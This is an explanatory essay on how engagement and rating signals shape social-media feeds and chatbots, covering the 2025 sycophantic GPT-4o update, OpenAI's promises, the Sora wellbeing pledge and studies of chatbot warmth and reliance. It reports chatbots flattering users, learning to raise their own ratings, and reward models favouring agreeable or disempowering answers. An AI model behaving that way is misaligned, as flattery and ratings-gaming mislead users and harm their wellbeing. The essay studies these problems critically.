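Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's experiments comes from leaks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran their own study on Twitter (now X), reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in a random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

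The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent tweets by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread) and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24 SD. Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 SD, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the tweets. Engagement and stated preference therefore diverged mainly on political tweets.

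Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

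People who stopped to consider each tweet still preferred those that favoured their own political side. Asking people to reflect therefore does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in chatbot ratings. Its effect may depend on the subject. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference, whereas some other group biases are automatic and weaken when people reflect.

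The simulated feed is limited evidence because nobody actually used it, and the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by an algorithm that favours engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained any. The team also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving people more tweets from their own side. This worked because many tweets had tied scores, but it depended on the researchers' judgment that hostility was bad as well as on users' ratings.

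### Effects on wellbeing

More favourable answers about posts and videos don't show that users' lives have improved, and platforms that looked for such improvements mostly found none. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing and life satisfaction by less than 0.05 SD, even after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking, which was meant to favour contact with friends and family, with the older system. Facebook found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, a survey that large could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 SD, so the effect on the average user was probably tiny.

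Product changes do affect answers to more specific questions. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of unfavourable comparison with other people fell by 2%, while general wellbeing stayed the same. One platform at the workshop said "a narrow scope works": it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but raising their general wellbeing was much harder. An average can also hide larger effects on a few people. For example, a feed full of diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

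In a field experiment reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured wellbeing independently of the platforms. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and randomly assigned each person to the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. A browser extension rearranged their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, posts that would appeal to both parties, or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

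Taken together, the alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 SD. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a change made for social reasons doesn't necessarily reduce use. People also reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD.

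The version that added news shows a problem with relying on users' reports. It reduced partisan hostility by 0.044 SD, the most of any version, but also had the worst effect on reported experience (−0.068 SD). A company that chose among the five versions by asking users about their experience would have rejected it. However, the version that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility almost as much without a clear effect on experience.

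Language models and other automated classifiers picked the posts in this experiment, so it didn't test ranking by survey answers. The designers were trying to affect polarisation or knowledge of the news, not wellbeing. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and the last survey had only 3,739 responses. Still, the experiment is another case in which wellbeing stayed about the same after people saw different content for months.

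A much larger change can affect subjective wellbeing. Allcott (2019) describes a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their subjective wellbeing rose, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Wellbeing questionnaires can therefore detect the difference between having a product and not having it. They are much less reliable at detecting the difference between two versions of a product, which is what a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to measure. Cunningham and colleagues also warn against concluding from the null results that platforms don't affect people's lives. Experiments that change the feed for some individuals miss what happens when every publisher and every friend adapts to the new ranking.

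### Where YouTube overrules its viewers

For some subjects, YouTube does not trust viewers' satisfaction even when it can measure that satisfaction well. The company wrote in 2021 that clicks, watchtime and surveys work for music and entertainment but not for news and scientific information, because someone may be "very satisfied" by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For these subjects it uses human evaluators, who follow published guidelines and consider what expertise a video requires and what reputation the speaker has. For health, it also relies on specialists such as doctors. YouTube trains a model on these judgments and uses it to score every video on the site. It then promotes news and information that score as authoritative, and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or spread harmful misinformation. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos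 in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching those it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

YouTube also says its surveys show that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. If so, ranking videos by their average rating would already push this content down. But a personalised system predicts how each viewer will rate a video, and a committed believer in a flat Earth will probably give the next video on the subject five stars. The more accurately the model predicts ratings, the more reliably it will recommend such videos to believers.

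Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that a score based purely on viewers' feedback assumes that people who watch extremist videos will dislike them, which she thought was very far from the truth. Recent videos from one channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 likes for every dislike. As with the Claude users who still believed in their conspiracies, surveying these viewers later would probably not change their ratings. YouTube let someone other than viewers decide, and it has had to defend its choice of what counts as authoritative ever since.

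### Choosing a video and writing an answer

A recommender system can only select from what other people have made. If no video explains that a particular viewer's sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel, YouTube can't recommend one, however highly the viewer would rate it, but a chatbot can write that explanation on request. It works from the user's side of the story, and that same user will rate the result. The reward can therefore shape every part of the answer, including its tone and what it leaves out.

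The catalogue isn't completely fixed. Video makers and publishers learn what ranks highly and produce more of it. Milli and colleagues expect this to matter a good deal in the long run, as do Stray and colleagues. But a video maker may need months to learn what works, while a chatbot in training gets a score for every attempt. The chatbot can also learn to please different people in different ways, whereas a single video has to please a large audience.

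Because many people watch the same video, a platform can also pool their opinions, so one viewer's odd rating matters little among thousands. If an evaluator marks a video as misleading, the platform can use that judgment for everyone who might see it later. But most chatbot answers are read by only one person. A developer can pay specialists to judge a sample and train a model to imitate them, as YouTube does, but that model then has to score text nobody has reviewed.

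Unlike a video, a chatbot could also raise its own survey ratings by telling users how much progress they have made, or by asking them to name something useful they learned. No one would have to intend this, because training would make such remarks more common if they went with higher scores, just as it made Meta AI say goodbye more often.

The two products also differ in when their value becomes clear. Viewers get most of a comedy clip's value by the time it ends, so a survey at that point can capture nearly all of it, but would miss much of the value of advice about leaving a job. The platforms' success in predicting immediate survey answers therefore supports using surveys for entertainment more than for advice.

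Facebook could only decide how far down the feed to put posts that brought people back but struck them as bad for the world; it could not rewrite them. A chatbot can change the answer itself, keeping the sympathetic tone of a flattering answer while adding the fact that the user needs to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues' crowd-workers usually preferred corrections that came with an explanation, so what people like and what helps them could conflict less for chatbots than for news feeds, provided that the reward can distinguish the better answer from the merely agreeable one.

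## What have chatbot developers promised, and what have they done?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed its use of short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its statements explain part of what happened, and much of the rest comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

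### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into an update. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it didn't say what that signal was. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI concluded internally that it had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked.

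The business-plan example shows how changes that pass separate tests can together make a model flatter more often than not. In that example, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when the weight $w$ on immediate ratings is above 0.6. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.5 and each of three adjustments adds 0.04. Any one adjustment alone raises $w$ to 0.54, where the honest answer still earns more and the trained model flatters about 35% of the time, up from 27%. All three together raise $w$ to 0.62, and the model flatters about 55% of the time.

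OpenAI had a second chance to catch the problem when it chose which model to release. Its engineers made many candidates, kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI considered daily and weekly return an important measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that tracking such figures was controversial inside the company when the practice began in early 2023.

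OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". Team members talk to a model and judge whether it behaves as it should. One member told the reporters that HH felt off, that it was too eager to keep the conversation going, and that it praised users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clearly anyone warned about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged it, although some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety checks that could stop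 a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

OpenAI released HH anyway, because the users who tried it had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

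That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI made GG the default again. It did not replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model, until August.

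HH is good evidence against choosing models by immediate ratings. It is weaker evidence for the slower signals that reformers propose, because HH also won on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters give the length of the A/B test, and a longer one might have turned out differently. It's also unclear whether anyone who liked HH during the test later changed their mind. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been the people who liked HH in the test. The people who noticed the problem before the release were staff with a clear idea of how the model was supposed to behave.

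### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI made its promises in three posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days of the rollback, a longer explanation followed on 2 May, and *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* came out on 4 August 2025. Their main commitments are listed below.

| Promise | What it concerns | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" (April) | Training | Very little, because OpenAI named no measure, weight or deadline |
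| Let users choose from several default personalities (April) | Product design | Whether the choices appear in ChatGPT |
| Treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch (May) | Testing | How released models behave, but not which launches OpenAI blocked |
| Explain known limitations when announcing updates (May) | Communication | Whether the announcements do so |
| Improve how it measures usefulness "over the long term" (August) | Testing | Very little, because OpenAI didn't describe the measurement |
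| Remind users to take breaks during long sessions (August) | Product design | Whether the reminders appear, but not whether they help |

The April promise is the only one that would directly give later satisfaction more influence over what the model learns, but it is also the vaguest. "Long-term user satisfaction" could mean the answer to a survey sent a month later, a renewed subscription, or a habit of opening the app every morning, and models trained on different measures could behave quite differently. The May post lists six changes to OpenAI's process, including an opt-in trial phase for some updates and more weight on hands-on testing, but none is about long-term satisfaction. OpenAI may still have been working on it, but the detailed commitments were about deciding what to release.

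OpenAI's May promise could have stopped HH if it had been in force a month earlier. The company committed to blocking a launch because of "qualitative signals" even when an A/B test looked good, a decision it had just got wrong with HH. Outsiders can test a released model for flattery, but if they find it, they can't tell whether OpenAI's testers missed it or the company overruled the testers. If OpenAI blocks a model, the public may never hear about it.

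In August OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But the only long-term measure it named was whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH succeeded by that measure. Return visits alone don't show whether a person benefited, so a company could track them for a year, truthfully describe them as a long-term signal, and still favour a chatbot that flatters users.

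Other parts of the August post are easier to check. OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend and would soon help the user weigh the decision instead, which anyone can test by asking it. Users who get the break reminder see a question about whether this is a good time to stop and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI also reported that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it build rubrics for evaluating long conversations.

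In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5's advice was better suited to the particular condition, but that it missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. OpenAI responded that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. A lab at MIT also found that GPT-5 was clearly better at handling simulated mental-health crises, but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

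These results show that the model's behaviour improved, but they can't show why. The cause could have been a lower weight on thumbs-up clicks, the physicians' rubrics or a better set of written examples. Nothing in the tests suggests that the improvement came from a signal collected from users weeks later.

### Pressure to raise daily use

Some users disliked GPT-5 because they found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that users would soon be able to choose a friendlier or quirkier personality, as the April post had promised.

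That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

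A growth target alone doesn't break any of OpenAI's promises, because people may come to a chatbot every day for good answers. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's aim "healthy engagement". But a user who returns for praise counts toward the target as much as one who returns for help, and Turley announced the target when OpenAI was struggling to retain users with the less flattering model. Facebook was in a similar position when its "bad for the world" model reduced visits, and it chose a weaker version. The reporters don't say that OpenAI weakened GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI also missed a larger target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

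In early December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. The reporters say these signals include users' one-click feedback, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's answers. Using these signals had already produced what one person who worked on GPT-4o called "a 'wow' bump" in the model's number of daily users.

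According to the same Journal article, as quoted in online reading notes by ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices, an approach that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. This training was a large part of the reason GPT-4o did so well with users, according to the article. The approach broadly resembles the comparison step of InstructGPT, but with the public in place of contractors and on a far larger scale. More data makes a reward model better at predicting what people choose, without making those choices a better guide to what helps them.

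If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI was relying on users' immediate choices well before the April update. Withdrawing HH removed the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't undo what earlier versions had learned from the comparisons. That may be why GG was sycophantic too. The article also reports that early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates because users liked the results.

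It is hard to say whether the December memo broke the April promise. "User signals" could include follow-up surveys, and OpenAI could collect more clicks while giving even more weight to later satisfaction. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it.

Another line from the memo makes the generous reading less likely. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann quotes Altman: "We should be at the top of things like LM arena." LM Arena is a public leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, so its scores are immediate ratings. OpenAI had therefore set itself a target for immediate preference that anyone could check, while its promise about long-term satisfaction had no number attached. Tangermann also says that OpenAI was chasing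 engagement even if that meant more sycophancy, but the words he quotes don't establish that.

### The six-month test for Sora

OpenAI made its most specific long-term promise about a different product, Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's, which it launched on 30 September 2025. In *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that a majority of users, looking back over the previous six months, should feel that using Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, he said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would close the service if it couldn't fix the problem.

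Unlike the April promise, the Sora promise has a question, a time span, a passing mark and a penalty. It comes close to the delayed surveys that reformers want for chatbots. But Sora would meet the standard even if 51% of users were slightly better off and 49% were much worse off.

The result would also depend on who received the survey. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and 400 are still using it six months later. If 280 of those 400 say their lives are better, Sora passes with 70%. But if only 120 of the 600 who left would say the same, the figure for all 1,000 is 40%, and Sora fails. People who were unhappy with an app are more likely to have deleted it, so a survey inside the app will tend to miss them.

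To answer Altman's question, people must also judge how their lives would have gone without Sora, which few can do reliably. The experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks avoided this problem by comparing randomly chosen groups. Because OpenAI released Sora by invitation, it could have done the same by choosing at random which groups of friends to invite first, then surveying both them and those still waiting.

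OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a more modest plan, a product feature that would "periodically poll users on their wellbeing" and offer them the option of adjusting their feed. OpenAI also said that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed and had designed the app to encourage people to make videos rather than watch them. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), teenagers had default limits on continuous scrolling. Users could see whether they got a poll or reached a limit, but they couldn't see what OpenAI did with their answers.

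OpenAI described its ranking in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026). The version dated 3 February lists signals such as views, likes, comments, remixes, followed accounts, requests to see less of something, and the user's ChatGPT history. The system used them to predict which videos a person might like to see and build on. The list doesn't include wellbeing polls. OpenAI presented the signals as examples, so the polls may have had some influence, but most of the signals it named are kinds of activity that social media platforms already use.

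Meta had launched a rival feed of short AI videos, Vibes, in the Meta AI app a week before Sora. O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* that both products recommended new videos based on what people had already engaged with. OpenAI recommended videos in much the same way as an ordinary video feed, though its stated aims were different.

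OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, before anyone could properly apply the six-month test. The announcement came six days short of six months after the launch, so no member of the public had yet used the app for that long. The app went offline on 26 April.

OpenAI gave commercial reasons for discontinuing Sora, its video app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up computing power, which Sora used heavily. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. In a podcast interview covered in Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026), Altman said OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

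Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, gives a more flattering account of the same interview, reporting that OpenAI closed Sora to avoid the addictive features that would have made it profitable. Business Today connects Altman's remark about addiction to the narrower decision not to build Sora into ChatGPT. That version fits better with the direct quotation and with the December memo, which had already named Sora as a project to pause. Çelebi also reports that the app was costing about $1 million a day while its users fell from one million to fewer than 500,000, which would be reason enough to close it however much the remaining users liked it.

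Altman had promised to discontinue Sora if it failed to improve people's lives. OpenAI did discontinue it, but none of these accounts includes results from the wellbeing polls. The closure therefore provides no evidence about whether a long-term test can restrain a company when its product is popular and profitable. The polls could have been very informative, since few companies have asked users of a new AI product how they feel over months.

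### Reliance on a chatbot

Developers have known for years that people can become dependent on chatbots. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought supplying the app was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm was foreseen.

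In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how it wants its chatbot to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattery. Claude should not encourage people to use it or depend on it more than is good for them. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

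Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. OpenAI's August post treated a return visit as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic's standard depends on why people return, which a count of returning users doesn't measure.

The constitution covers the model's conduct, and Askell and colleagues write that it also plays a crucial role in training. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers during training using the written principles, so that Anthropic doesn't rely solely on human feedback. If a draft reply told a user that their sister was entirely to blame for a quarrel, the model might criticise the draft for relying on one side's account and revise it to acknowledge this.

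In a delayed survey, users would answer a question much like "Would you endorse this on reflection?" Here, the model estimates their answer instead, so Anthropic can apply the standard to every response in training without waiting a month for replies. But the model's estimate may be wrong, and the constitution's passages on wellbeing don't describe any survey that would reveal the error.

The standard also has to work for people who never come to regret bad advice. The Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories and still believed them would probably have endorsed their reliance on the chatbot. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to look beyond the user's own judgment and draw on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are harmful. They also warn against paternalism and moralising, so Claude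 has to judge when concern for a user becomes interference.

Anthropic prefers to explain its aims and cultivate judgment because it has found that training a model on narrow rules can affect its behaviour broadly. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, goblin metaphors spread in a similar way from one personality to the rest of the chatbot. The effects of a crude wellbeing rule could also spread, leading a chatbot to recommend therapy in response to minor complaints.

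OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. A written aim therefore gives little protection unless the company enforces it through its rewards and release tests. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own".

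Because both documents are public, outsiders can compare what a chatbot does with what its developer says it should do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and says it will report discrepancies, for instance in the system cards it publishes with new models. Anthropic also describes, in a post on protecting users' wellbeing, how Claude performs on tests for sycophancy and in conversations about suicide and self-harm. These tests assess Claude's responses but don't measure how users are doing a month later.

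Outsiders know much less about the rewards themselves. They can't learn from the constitution how heavily its passages on wellbeing are weighted in training relative to people's ratings. Meta's researchers, by contrast, published the weights they used in their experiment with hearts.

In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, an Anthropic reward model sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. That model may be older than the current constitution, so the result doesn't show that the constitution failed. Repeating the test on Anthropic's current reward models would show whether they favour the kind of help the constitution describes.

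## Does coming back show that a chatbot helped?

Companies already know whether each user comes back, which gives them a long-term signal without a survey. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, although HH, the flattering version it withdrew, also did well on daily return. Coming back takes more effort than giving a thumbs-up, and by then the user has had some time to find out whether the last answer was any good.

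### The case for counting returns

In a podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, to divide 100 points among the figures he watches. Turley said of long-term retention, "I would put all my points there". He argued that if enough people come back in three months, the product must be solving their problems. He had just said that there is no single thing to optimise for, so he was probably ranking the measures rather than proposing to ignore the rest.

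His argument works well for tools. Someone whose chatbot keeps writing code that doesn't run can switch to a competitor in a minute. Three months is also long enough for people to find out that some advice was bad. Paying is a more considered choice than visiting. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul". That is less convincing when a subscription renews automatically, because people then keep paying unless they decide to stop.

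The host also showed Turley a chart, based on another company's data, in which the share of ChatGPT users still active falls and later rises as former users return. Turley said people need months to work out which parts of their lives they can hand over to a chatbot. These returns are better evidence of value than daily visits, because someone who has been away for two months has no daily habit left and presumably has a reason to come back, but that reason could also be an advertisement or a new free feature.

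Effective help can also lower retention. OpenAI wrote in its August post that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and the same is true of fewer visits. A user may come back every evening about a half-solved dispute with a landlord, then have no need to ask about it once it is settled. This may not matter much for a general assistant, because a satisfied user will return with the next problem. It matters more for a chatbot that people use mainly for one continuing need, such as company.

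Chai Research, which runs an app for social chatbots, showed early on that a company can raise retention by optimizing for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from users' interactions and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. People evidently preferred the new chatbot, but neither figure measures whether the longer conversations did them any good.

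### A model of two minds

People don't always want what they choose, as when someone finishes a bowl of crisps without meaning to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically for online platforms. They assume that the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour.

The model divides each user into two decision processes. The impulsive one reacts to the current item, such as a video or post, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. The reflective one looks ahead and considers what else the user could be doing. When the impulsive one loses interest, and only then, the reflective one decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective process's preferences as what the person really wants.

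Four quantities determine what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective process.
- $W$ is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective process still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that impulse carries the user on to the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective process is still interested, which lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $v-W$ per item. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ in lost time. The expected benefit and length of a visit are therefore

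$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, and the platform makes its content more and more moreish.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Benefit per visit | Does the user come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | Only just |
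| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | No |

Visits get longer as their benefit shrinks, until the user suddenly quits. A company that tracked only the length of visits would see steady improvement until then.

In the basic model, people decide whether to visit or return through reflection rather than impulse, taking into account how long impulse is likely to keep them there. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay. If visits lengthen while the number of visitors falls, the content is probably too moreish.

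In the model, retention is some evidence that a chatbot helped, but it is a coarse measure. The user in the table returns just as reliably when a visit is worth 1 as when it is worth 4. Retention also depends on what else people could be doing. With the same content, a user whose time elsewhere is worth 1.2 quits once $p$ passes 0.75, while one whose time is worth only 0.8 stays until about 0.85. People with the poorest alternatives stay longest, and for a companion chatbot these may be its loneliest users. If the chatbot gradually replaced their friends, $W$ would fall and they would be more likely to return, even though their lives had become worse. The model doesn't cover that case, because it holds $W$ fixed.

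Its defence of retention also depends on users deliberately deciding to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this fails when people come across a platform's videos embedded elsewhere, and they leave habit formation to future work. Chatbot companies are also moving towards visits that users don't deliberately start. Turley told BG2Pod that with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares information unasked, "the model's prompting you". If a notification starts the conversation, or the user opens the app out of habit, the visit is weaker evidence of what that person would choose on reflection.

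Flattery causes a different problem. When people reflect on whether to return, they have to judge correctly how much good a visit will do. They can usually do this with crisps, because they feel slightly ill afterwards. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' study found the sycophantic chatbot about as objective as the critical one and were more willing to consult it again. Someone who mistakes flattery for objective advice returns after careful thought, but on the basis of a false belief.

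### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, because a person can do one without the other. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots that act like friends. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

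To vary a chatbot's warmth while changing little else, the team found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior such as joking, claiming feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. Adding this "steering vector" makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. The team randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, where 0 is the ordinary model. It also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

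The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
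| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of the week increased for everyone, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase, though, came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting the chatbot had separated from liking it.

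That is true of the trends, but even in the twentieth conversation people found the warm versions more engaging. Waiting a month before asking for a rating would have cut the warm versions' lead by 62% without reversing it. The strength that people found most engaging, +0.5, also most increased their intention to seek AI companionship. A developer who used that stated intention instead of immediate ratings would therefore have picked the same version.

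The results showed more clearly that people can want a chatbot's company without benefiting from it. The team combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into two scores, for emotional and social health. After a month, neither score differed detectably between people using the warm and cold versions. The effect of topic was more troubling. People assigned to personal conversations were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those assigned to policy debates, but they rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful and their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 SD. Talking about policy may have been good for people, so this doesn't establish that the personal conversations did harm.

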